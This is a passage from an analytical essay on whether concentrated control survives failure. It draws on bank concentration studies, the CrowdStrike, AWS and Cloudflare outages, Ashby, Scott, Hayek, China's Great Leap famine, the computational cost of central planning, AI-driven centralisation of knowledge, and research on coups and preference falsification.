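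Some researchers have begun to relax these assumptions. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* studies threshold cascades in networks whose links can change, and *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* examines how to contain cascades. Changing links could help or harm. A factory that drops a failing supplier in time may save itself and its customers, but if every factory then turns to the same surviving supplier, they create a new hub and may overload it.

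The main difference between a ruler and a node is that a ruler can see trouble coming and rearrange the network around himself. He can store fuel, train deputies or cut off a rebellious province. Most of these measures work only while the centre is working. A control room that loses power in a blackout can't split the grid, and if only a dictator may give orders, no one has the authority to organise a response when he has a stroke. Concentration is therefore most dangerous where the hub likely to fail is also the only authority that could contain the failure. A ruler can avoid this by giving deputies authority to act without him, but he then has to trust them not to use it against him.

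## What failures at dominant banks and technology firms have shown

Network models can show how far a failure spreads, but not whether the owner of the failed hub stays dominant. Comparing figures from before and after real failures helps answer both questions. Since 2008, faults at a few large banks and technology firms have harmed millions of people, and most of the firms that dominated their markets still dominate them.

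### Banks that became alike

Before 2008, American banks turned many home loans into complex securities, which they sold to investors or kept. When borrowers began to default, it was hard to tell what these securities were worth or which banks would lose most. The panic that followed was mainly a run on short-term loans from the money markets, whereas earlier panics had been runs on deposits (Baily, Bekker and Holmes, 2015, *The big four banks*).

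In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), the economist Andrew Haldane and the zoologist Robert May argued that banks had made the whole system riskier by each trying to be safe. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over many kinds of asset. But if every bank does this, they all end up with much the same assets, and whatever ruins one may ruin the rest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had also come to rely on the same sources of short-term funding and to manage their risks with the same models.

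In their simplest example, there are N banks and N kinds of asset. Each kind has a small chance e of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different kind, all of them fail with probability e^N. If each bank holds an equal mix of every kind, any one of them fails with probability N^N e^N / N!, and since the banks are identical, they all fail together. With five banks and e = 1%, this gives:

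| | One particular bank fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Every bank holds the same mix | about 1 in 380 million | about 1 in 380 million |

Diversifying makes total collapse 26 times as likely in this example. It still looks well worth doing, because each bank becomes millions of times safer and total collapse remains extremely rare. But the example assumes that different assets lose value independently and that no single loss can bankrupt a bank with a mixture of assets. A large enough loss on one kind of asset would bankrupt every bank that held the same mix, just as it would bankrupt every bank in a group that shares losses equally. Haldane and May report that similarity between banks also raises the risk to the whole system in more realistic versions of their model.

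Banks that hold similar assets can also make each other's losses worse. When a bank fails to repay its debts, its lenders divide the loss between them, so the damage weakens as it spreads. But a failing bank may also have to sell its assets cheaply, which lowers their value at every other bank that holds them, and this damage grows with each failure.

All of this could happen without a dominant bank, since a thousand small banks could all hold the same mix of assets. Haldane and May treat size as a further danger. They compare the largest banks to people who infect unusually many others in an epidemic, and would make them hold much larger reserves. They do not object to hubs in general, since they also see merit in routing trades in complex securities through a central clearing house, as long as it is extremely robust.

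### The largest banks after the crisis

In 2008, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the American authorities steered other very large troubled firms into mergers. JPMorgan Chase acquired Bear Stearns, Bank of America acquired Merrill Lynch and Countrywide, and Wells Fargo acquired Wachovia. These three buyers and Citigroup became known as the Big Four.

How much the crisis increased concentration depends on the measure. The first row below combines figures from two Federal Reserve reports, *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2007* (2007) and *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2008* (2009). The second row comes from Fortune's *By every measure the big banks are bigger* (2013), and the other two come from Baily and colleagues.

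| Share of US banking | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Assets of the ten largest banks | about 53% (end of 2007) | about 54% (end of 2008) |
| Loans of the five largest banks | 38% (before the crisis) | 42% (2013) |
| Assets of the Big Four, leaving out Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | 52.5% (2008) | 51.2% (2014) |
| Assets of the Big Four, counting those two firms from 2009 | 52.5% (2008) | 45.2% (2013) |

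The fall in the last row mostly reflects a change in what counts as a bank, since Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies during the crisis. *Two Centuries of U.S. Banking Concentration*, by Fohlin and Jaremski, shows that concentration rose faster from the mid-1990s and that the rise slowed during the Great Recession. The crisis therefore left the largest American banks about as dominant as before. JPMorgan Chase was still the biggest at the end of 2025, with $4.4 trillion in assets, according to S&P Global (2026).

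*Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023), a much larger study, suggests that this is normal. It uses the balance sheets of more than 11,000 banks in 17 rich countries since 1870 to compare each country's five largest banks with the rest. In the years before a crisis, the largest banks typically took more risk than smaller ones. They then suffered bigger losses, yet they failed less often and usually came out with a larger share of the market. Gains after crises account for about 40% of the long-run rise in their share.

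Large banks had two protections. Governments were much more likely to rescue a top-five bank on the verge of failure than one ranked between sixth and twentieth, and depositors tended to stay. Customers usually took their money out when a small bank's share price collapsed, but a large bank could lose 90% of its market value with only modest withdrawals. Baron and colleagues suggest that depositors may have expected a rescue, although large banks may also have had more varied customers.

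Half of the banks that were in their country's top five in 1910 were still there more than a century later. If the risk was constant, each had about a 0.7% chance of losing that position in any year, roughly a third of the rate at which Geddes and colleagues found that monarchies ended. But a bank's shareholders can lose 90% of their shares' value even if the government saves the bank and it goes on to dominate the market for another fifty years.

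In the same data, countries dominated by a few large banks had crises about as often as others, but their economies suffered more when a crisis came. These countries may also differ in other ways that matter. Canada is often cited as a concentrated system that is unusually safe. Baron and colleagues think its reputation is exaggerated because people judge it by how few of its banks failed. Few Canadian banks failed in the Great Depression, but Canada was among the worst of the 17 countries on measures such as the fall in lending.

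### A faulty security update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was far out of proportion to their number.

CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer rather than a single program. An update told the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it looked for the missing one, it read memory that it should not have, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. It took about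 six days to get roughly 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations running again.

CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. A supplier with half as many customers would presumably have crashed about half as many, so concentration made the failure larger. But CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage with the same number of customers. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, it would have crashed only about 85,000. It has since begun to release such updates in stages.

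CrowdStrike kept its position after the failure. Six months later it reported that it was retaining about 97% of subscription revenue from existing customers, much as before, and that its annual recurring revenue had grown by 23% in a year. Some customers were still bound by long contracts, so retention in the first few months is weak evidence that they were content. CrowdStrike's share price fell by about a third within weeks but later recovered.

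CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost of the incident. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike itself reported costs of tens of millions of dollars a quarter. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike. If courts regularly made suppliers pay for losses of that size, a failure like this could threaten even a dominant firm.

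### Amazon and Cloudflare

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other businesses. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at its data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services such as Slack and Snapchat for more than 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The fault began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, and DNS, the system that matches names to network addresses.

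AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to a safeguard. One program draws up lists of DynamoDB's addresses, and three others in separate places put the lists into use, so that the work continues if one breaks. One of the three was running unusually slowly. A second put a newer list into use and began to delete old ones, but the slow program then replaced the new list with an outdated one. The second program deleted that list, which left DynamoDB with no address, and the programs couldn't repair the error. This is close to what Charles Perrow called a normal accident, in which spare parts interact in a way nobody planned.

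Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but by then the fault had spread:

1. The system that manages AWS's physical servers uses DynamoDB to keep track of them, and it had lost touch with many. When the database returned, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.
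2. The resulting backlog delayed the network settings that new servers needed.
3. Another system tested new servers before their settings had arrived, judged some of them faulty and took working equipment out of service. Engineers had to turn off this automatic protection to bring the equipment back.

Because AWS separates its regions, customers who kept copies of their data outside Virginia could still use them. Servers already running in Virginia also stayed healthy. But the separation was incomplete. Some customers of AWS's data-analysis service couldn't run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because a function in every region relied on Virginia. AWS also turned off the faulty address programs worldwide until it could fix them, presumably because other regions had the same flaw.

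InfoQ (2025) reported that after the outage, customers discussed leaving public clouds or spreading their work over several regions. But AWS's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about 24% higher than a year earlier. AWS was losing some market share because Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses were growing faster, but it had also been losing share before the outage, so it is hard to attribute much of the loss to the outage.

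Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up about a fifth of all websites, had a worldwide failure on 18 November 2025. According to its account, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The file was then too large for the software that reads it, and the software crashed. Cloudflare sends out a new version of this file every few minutes, so the error quickly reached its whole network.

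At first Cloudflare's service kept recovering and failing again, because only part of the database had changed and some versions of the file were good. Engineers suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by sending out an older version of the file. On 5 December, another change that reached the whole network at once caused a shorter outage. Even so, the company's revenue that quarter was about a third higher than a year earlier.

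AWS commits to publishing a report after any major failure, and as of July 2026 the latest on its list was the October 2025 outage. The list does not cover Amazon's online shop, which failed in March 2026. People disagreed about whether changes that engineers had made with the help of AI were to blame. Even if AI wrote code as reliably as people do, it could contribute to such failures by letting engineers make more changes. If one change in 10,000 causes an outage, a company that makes 20,000 changes a year should expect two outages, and one that uses AI to make 40,000 should expect four. Amazon loses its own sales when the shop fails, so it has a more direct reason to prevent those failures than to prevent losses at the businesses that rent its servers.

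### One strong supplier or many weak ones

Heavy reliance on one kind of software is usually called a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Daniel Geer and six other security experts applied the idea to Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Nearly all desktop computers then ran Windows, so a malicious program that could break into one could break into most of them. They also argued that Microsoft preserved its dominance by tying its products closely together to make it hard for customers to leave, and that this made the software more complex and therefore easier to attack.

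Geer and his co-authors were mainly worried about attackers, who gain more from finding a flaw when more computers share it. The failures at CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare were accidents, which shows that a shared flaw can cause widespread harm even without an attacker. Despite these risks, Windows is still the most widely used desktop system, though it has lost some market share since 2003.

Defenders of large suppliers reply that one company with excellent engineers may fail much less often than many companies with mediocre ones. Suppose 1,000 hospitals all use a supplier that fails once in twenty years. On average, 50 hospitals a year lose service. If the hospitals are instead split equally among ten weaker suppliers, each of which fails once every two years, the average rises to 500 a year, and each hospital loses service ten times as often.

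For patients, it also matters how many hospitals lose service at once. If 100 do, ambulances can go to the other 900, but if all 1,000 do, ambulances have nowhere to go. Suppose the harm from a failure rises with the square of the number of hospitals affected. The large supplier then causes 1,000² / 20, or 50,000, units of harm a year. The small ones have five failures a year between them, each causing 100² units of harm, also 50,000 in total. In this example, the large supplier is better if harm rises more slowly than the square, and worse if it rises faster.

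Splitting the market also helps only if the ten suppliers don't all build their products on the same software. The large supplier could divide its customers into ten groups and update one group at a time. That would protect against faulty updates, though not against a flaw already in the software.

### Who bears the loss

Even large failures seem to have been unlikely to remove the biggest banks and technology firms from control. Their concentrated systems failed widely, but the firms kept their dominant positions, and customers, taxpayers and shareholders bore most of the losses.

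Smaller firms are easier to abandon. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. In 2011 an intruder forged certificates in its name. When this became known, browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and within weeks the company was bankrupt. Its customers could switch to another company's certificates, whereas a business that has built everything on AWS may need months or years to move. This suggests that concentration can protect a firm from the consequences of its failures, because customers have fewer alternatives and governments have more reason to step in.

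A ruler may be more secure than a dominant firm, because his subjects can't switch to a competitor as customers can when their contracts end, and no court can make him pay for the harm he causes. But the largest banks survived partly because governments rescued them, and AWS could repair its data centres while the rest of the economy went on working. A ruler who controlled the whole society would have nobody outside his control to provide the money, electricity or spare parts for a recovery.

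## Whether a central controller can know enough to govern

The ruler of a whole society has to notice failures himself and choose remedies that work, because nobody outside his control can step in. He therefore needs to find out what is happening in places he never visits. Critics of central control have long argued that nobody at the centre can know enough, but some economists now think AI could change this.

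### Requisite variety

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described a limit on any regulator, anything that responds to disturbances to keep some result steady. A thermostat is a regulator, and so is a government that tries to keep every district fed.

Suppose a government faces 1,000 possible disturbances and has ten standard responses, such as sending grain or troops. Ashby assumed that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so at most ten disturbances can end in that outcome. The 1,000 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 100 outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the government would need 1,000 responses.

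Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct possibilities, and with logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online introduction, gives the formula as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes. K is the variety that buffers absorb before anyone has to respond. In base 10, the example without buffers is 3 − 1 = 2, which means 10², or 100, outcomes. If full granaries made most bad harvests harmless, so that only 50 of the 1,000 disturbances still differed in their effects, K would be 1.3 and there could be as few as five outcomes.

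Delegating also gives a ruler more possible responses. Three officials who each choose independently among ten responses can produce 1,000 combinations, though they still have to pick the right one.

Ashby's law of requisite variety follows from his definitions, and Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology that doesn't apply to every kind of control. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment, though it can only increase or decrease its random movement.

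For a ruler, the more important gap in Ashby's law is that it measures the number of possible outcomes but not how much each one matters. A government with ten possible responses may leave a hundred kinds of local misery unresolved, but if none of them threatens the ruler, those ten responses are enough to keep him in power. The law limits him much more tightly if he wants to run everything well.

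### Making a country simpler

A controller can also reduce the number of things that can happen. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how governments have done this. To tax people and recruit soldiers, officials needed to know who lived where and what they owned, so they imposed fixed surnames and standard measures, and mapped landholdings. Scott called this making a society legible.

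Scott's first example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, all the same age, because these were easy to count, cut and sell. The first generation grew well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. Later generations did worse, and Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30%. The foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, removing much of the life that kept the soil fertile. Storms and pests also did more damage where all the trees were alike. The harm took about a century to become obvious.

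In Ashby's terms, the foresters reduced the variety they had to manage, but they also destroyed buffers, so the forest was easier to control for several decades and harder to control afterwards. A ruler who plans to stay for thirty years may find this trade-off acceptable, but one who plans to stay for a thousand should not.

People also adapt to whatever the centre measures. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which an official could count from the street. People built houses with fewer openings, and according to Scott the damage to health lasted more than a century.

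Simplification can serve the ruler even when it fails the population. Scott thought Soviet collective farms were bad at growing food but quite effective at letting the state decide what peasants planted and take a large share of the harvest. He also argued that simplification led to the worst disasters only where an authoritarian state imposed an ambitious scheme on people too weak to resist. Simplification alone doesn't explain these disasters, since most countries have surnames and land registers but haven't had a catastrophe.

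### Why the centre doesn't hear

Some knowledge is hard to send to the centre. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places. A foreman, for example, knows that one machine jams in damp weather, and a driver knows which bridge floods. Statistics leave out most of this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that, because circumstances keep changing, the people familiar with them should make the decisions.

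Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and factories all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

Even the information that reaches planners may be of poor quality. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) cites a Soviet-era researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% building models.

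Hayek's problem would exist even if everybody were honest, because a foreman who is eager to help may still have no way to put what he knows on a form. Better forms would help with that, but not with the separate problem of false reports, where the foreman knows the machine has broken but writes that it works because the last man who reported a breakdown went to prison.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called a version of this second problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from what they tell him, including whether they support him. A ruler might think a plan has a 50% chance of working. If a governor would praise a good plan 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, the governor's praise should raise the ruler's confidence to 90%. If fear makes the governor praise bad plans 90% of the time too, the praise should leave the ruler's confidence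 at 50%.

A ruler who knows that the praise he hears is unreliable is left uncertain, but he can move slowly or pay for independent information. A ruler who believes the praise is more dangerous. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how even a calculating dictator can end up in this position. Repression reduces the immediate threat to him but gives him more to lose if he falls later. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

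### The Great Leap famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, mostly in the countryside. It came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) is the most direct test of how far the central government's ignorance was to blame.

"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" first shows that the countryside had enough food overall. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, about 2,300 calories per person per day remained there. The paper estimates that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,900 for heavy labour and healthy children. Millions could starve only because some places had far less food than others.

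The government set each region's grain delivery target in advance. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based the targets on harvests from two or more years before. They also took a larger share from fertile regions. If a harvest failed, the collective farms still had to deliver the full amount.

Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. The fertile region normally grows 250 tons and the poorer one 170, but one year in five both lose a fifth of their harvest. The government takes a fixed amount from each region every year, set so that all three average about 134 tons.

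| | Government takes | Left in a normal year | Left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile region | 106 tons | 144 tons | 94 tons |
| Poorer region | 29 tons | 141 tons | 107 tons |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tons of grain and needs only 300, yet the fertile region goes hungry. It loses more grain than other regions when harvests fall, and the government still takes as much as it would from a better harvest.

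Data from 19 provinces show the same pattern. In the famine years, more people died where farms produced more food per head, but Meng and colleagues didn't find this in other years. Officials had falsified many harvest figures, so the researchers estimated production from weather, land and other factors. They also checked the pattern against the number of survivors in each county in the 1990 census. By their rough calculation, the fixed rule explains 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. They can't tell how much of the harm came from taking too much grain and how much came from sending relief too late.

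The blog Marginal Revolution (2010), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, called an earlier version of the study an applied study of Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, another critic of planning. That is only partly right, because the weight of a harvest, unlike the foreman's feel for his machine, is a single number. Officials in Beijing could have learned it from a village leader if communications had been better and they had believed him.

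Beijing had reasons not to base its grain targets on local reports. Local leaders had often reported too little grain so that they could keep some back, while others reported too much to impress their superiors. Meng and colleagues suggest that a fixed target helped the government because nobody could change it by lying. But it also meant that the target stayed the same when local leaders truthfully reported a failed harvest.

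Fear and the concentration of power made this worse. About seven men made almost all the decisions about grain, and Mao cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the officials who could have estimated harvests. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine in July 1959, the leadership disregarded him, and Mao soon dismissed him. Mao did know the general danger. Two years earlier he had warned his party against taking too much grain, which he believed had turned Soviet peasants against Stalin.

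The famine supports the claim that concentrated control can fail on an enormous scale, but the regime survived it. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after most of the victims had probably died. It then sent grain to the villages, started importing food, and cut its share of the harvest from nearly 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965. It blamed the weather and corrupt officials, and let peasants punish local leaders. Mao remained the dominant leader until his death in 1976, and his party still governs China.

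The Chinese government eventually corrected the policy without a change of ruler, and the country had no later famine. It didn't need accurate reports to do this, because after millions of deaths the error was obvious. A ruler can stay in power even if he learns of his errors only after mass deaths, provided the people dying cannot remove him. But he couldn't survive an error that destroyed his government before he saw the evidence, as a lost nuclear war might.

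### The cost of computing a plan

Even if every village reported honestly and at once, someone would still have to turn the reports into a plan. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable set of goods that an economy can make from limited resources. It assumes that making twice as much takes twice the inputs. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*) estimated how long the calculation would take for a whole country.

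The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products. A plan that accounts for transport must treat a coat in Moscow and a coat in Smolensk as different goods. Shalizi assumed 1,000 locations, so the planner would have to choose 12 billion quantities. With the methods he considered, computing time grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities, so a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long. A desktop computer in 2012 could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a few minutes. Even if it had taken one second, the national plan would have taken about a thousand years. Accepting a less accurate plan would save little time.

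Critics replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown that planning was feasible. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi answered that Cockshott had solved the easier problem of adding up the resources needed once planners have decided what to make and how. If every coat must contain three metres of wool, planners can easily work out how much wool a million coats need. They would find it much harder to decide whether the wool should go into coats or blankets, and which factory should use it.

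Shalizi thinks the obstacle is the scale of the problem, so faster computers can help. If computers had doubled in speed every two years since 2012, they would now be about 128 times as fast, and computing his plan would take eight years. But much of the actual improvement has come from using many processors at once, and Shalizi doubts that this helps much unless the economy divides into weakly connected parts. If it does, each part becomes its own planning centre, and someone has to coordinate them.

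Better algorithms may help more than faster computers. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method in which the number of steps grows roughly as n^2.37. From Shalizi's starting point of one second, this method would take about five months to compute the plan, but it relies on ways of multiplying large tables of numbers that are not yet practical. With a million locations instead of a thousand, it would take about five million years. Computing power has therefore weakened the objection but not removed it, and how strong the objection remains depends on how detailed a plan the ruler wants.

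Planning a real economy is also harder than solving a linear program. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew whether it carries two passengers or two hundred, and no general method handles such fixed costs efficiently. Shalizi notes that the same difficulty undermines the proofs that markets find the best allocation, so it doesn't show that planners would do worse than markets.

A plan also needs a goal. Someone has to decide the relative value of millions of goods, such as how many towels a coat is worth, and Shalizi applies Ashby's law to argue that a dictator can't do this any better than another person. The dictator has to delegate, but his planners don't know his preferences about most of these trade-offs because he has none. An AI system could fill in the missing values, though the dictator might then have little idea of what he had chosen.

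A ruler may still succeed, because he doesn't need the best possible plan or a plan for everything. Shalizi points out that central banks already plan in a sense, by setting a few important prices and leaving the rest to others. A ruler can likewise control the army, the banks and the power stations while letting people trade coats as they please.

### Moving knowledge to the centre

Planning software needs data, but what Hayek's foreman knows is still in his head. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that very capable AI could turn such knowledge into something others can own, and let the centre process far more information than any head office can today. They expect this to lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers.

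One model has a local manager, a headquarters, a physical asset such as a shop, and the knowledge of how to run it. The manager and headquarters each decide how much effort to invest, then bargain over the profits. Whichever of them owns both the shop and the knowledge could walk away and still earn something, so that side has a stronger bargaining position and more reason to invest.

Suppose each unit of the manager's effort adds 4 to the two sides' joint profits, each unit of the headquarters' effort adds 8, and x units of effort cost x²/2. If the owner of both assets can earn half as much alone, bargaining lets that owner keep three quarters of what their effort adds, while anyone else keeps half.

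| Who owns what | Joint profit after the cost of effort |
|---|---|
| Manager owns the shop and the knowledge | 31.5 |
| Headquarters owns the shop, manager keeps the knowledge | 30 |
| Headquarters owns both | 36 |

If the knowledge can't leave the manager's head, only the first two arrangements are possible, and the manager should own the shop. Taking the shop away from him weakens his incentive without strengthening anyone else's, since a shop is useless to people who can't run it. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the third arrangement becomes possible and is the best of the three. But if the manager's effort were more productive than the centre's, he should still own both the shop and the knowledge. Transferable knowledge therefore makes central control possible, but it is worthwhile only where the centre's contribution matters enough.

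Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in slides for a workshop on the chapter, list several forces that work against centralisation. AI may struggle with rare situations and physical skills, and it could strengthen local managers as much as headquarters. But they add that single AI systems seem to outperform complicated teams of them, which may favour the centre. Their early evidence includes rising concentration in American retailing, but that trend began long before today's AI, so little can be inferred from it about AI's effect. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that the model is right to highlight the possibility of centralisation.

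Firms have begun to collect this kind of knowledge. *Labor as Capital* describes how they can record in detail how skilled employees work, train AI on the recordings, and use that AI at other sites. Workers who expect this have a reason to hide their best methods, just as Chinese villages hid grain. Monitoring may prevent some of the hiding, but workers can also decide not to develop skills that the company will copy.

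That response could leave the centre worse informed in the long run. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may reduce people's incentive to invest in their own knowledge. Local circumstances keep changing, so copied knowledge goes out of date, and somebody or something has to keep learning about the damp machine and the flooded bridge. Sensors and robots may eventually do much of that. Until they can, a controller who removes the rewards for local expertise depletes the knowledge he depends on.

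### Learning from frightened people

Even if AI makes knowledge easier to transfer, it doesn't make people more honest. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2022) that AI may leave autocrats more deluded. Democracies learn what people think through elections and open debate. Software that analyses what people write and do seems to give an autocrat the same information without the political risk, and the data can also help him suppress protest. But the software learns from a society in which people already hide their views, so it may present the regime's own beliefs to him as independent findings.

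Democracies have biased software too. Farrell and colleagues think democracies are better placed to correct it, because people whom an algorithm treats unfairly can complain in public with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the people at the top may never learn that the bias exists.

More sensors don't necessarily solve this. Suppose a government uses satellite pictures to estimate harvests so it no longer has to trust village leaders. It trains software on past pictures and the harvests that villages reported for the same fields. If the villages exaggerated by 20%, the software's estimates will also be 20% too high, and they will match the false reports closely enough to reassure an official who compares the two.

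Censorship can distort software in a similar way. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared simple language models trained on two encyclopedias, Baidu Baike, which has to follow Chinese censorship rules, and the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The models learned different word associations. The Baidu model, for example, linked "democracy" to more negative terms. These differences affected how software built on the models judged the tone of news headlines. The two encyclopedias also have different writers, so censorship may not explain the whole gap. Today's models learn from far more text, much of it from abroad, which may dilute the effect.

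A ruler's censors have to read what they delete, so he could keep an uncensored collection of people's writing for his own use. That would recover the complaints people wrote, but not the ones they were too frightened to write. As his censorship becomes more effective, a larger share of the missing information goes unwritten.

A central controller can get better information about measurable facts by sampling at random. If yields vary between fields with a standard deviation of 30%, inspectors who weigh the crop in 400 randomly chosen fields can estimate the average to within about 3%, with 95% confidence. If Mao's government had done this in the autumn of 1959, it could have learned the size of the harvest before it collected the grain. But the inspectors would have had to believe they could safely report a bad harvest only months after Peng's dismissal.

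## How rulers lose the people who enforce their orders

Frightened officials may misinform a ruler, but he needs them to collect taxes, guard the palace and arrest his opponents. Most of the dictators forced out of office since the Second World War were removed by insiders like these rather than by crowds.

### The ruler's own circle

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

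| What ended the dictator's rule | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers take part, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. Narrower definitions produce similar results. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a data set in which coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015.

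These figures probably understate the importance of crowds, because insiders may turn on a ruler only after protests make him look weak. They also leave out dictators who died in office, so they show which dangers are most common but not how likely a dictator is to fall.

Svolik argues that coups arise because no court can make a dictator keep his promise to share power with his generals and ministers. Their only real protection is the threat to remove him. If he takes a little more power than they agreed, they have to decide whether stopping him is worth risking their lives. If he gets away with this several times, he may become too strong for them to threaten.

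Few dictators gain enough power to be largely safe from their own circle. If doing so took five successful power grabs, and each had a 30% chance of provoking a successful coup, only about 17% would make it. But those who do are rarely overthrown by insiders. Stalin died of a stroke, foreign invaders removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's rule. This complicates the view that concentrated power undermines itself, since beyond a certain point more power seems to protect a ruler from the people most likely to depose him.

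A ruler needs soldiers, but the weapons that let them crush a revolt also let them overthrow him. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had come to power by ousting his predecessor, kept his army small and poorly equipped. This made a military coup harder but left him less force to use against a crowd. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) describe a similar dilemma in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*. Leaders tend to liberalise when they fear the masses and tighten their rule when they fear the elite, so a leader who fears both has no obvious response.

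Formal institutions can help a dictator and his allies trust each other. If a ruling committee meets regularly and has fixed rules, its members can see when the leader breaks those rules, and they are less likely to start a coup over a false rumour. But Svolik argues that such rules bind a leader only if his colleagues could remove him. China's collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were about as powerful as their colleagues, but it had not constrained Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, under Xi Jinping, which fits Svolik's argument.

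### Why revolutions come as a surprise

In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure. Sixteen months later he fled the country. In spring 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put it down. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, attributes such surprises to what he calls preference falsification. People who hate a government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, so nobody knows how many would join a revolt.

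In Kuran's model, one person's choice has almost no effect on who governs, so people consider only the consequences for themselves. They gain more from siding with the opposition when it has more supporters, because those supporters give them company and protection. They also suffer from pretending to believe something they don't.

A simplified version shows when somebody switches sides. Let S be the share of people who openly support the opposition. Joining it brings a benefit of aS, while staying with the government brings b(1 − S). A person's private view x runs from 0, fully for the government, to 1, fully against it. Being honest about that view is worth cx to someone who joins the opposition and c(1 − x) to someone who stays. The person therefore joins when

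S > (b + c(1 − 2x)) / (a + b).

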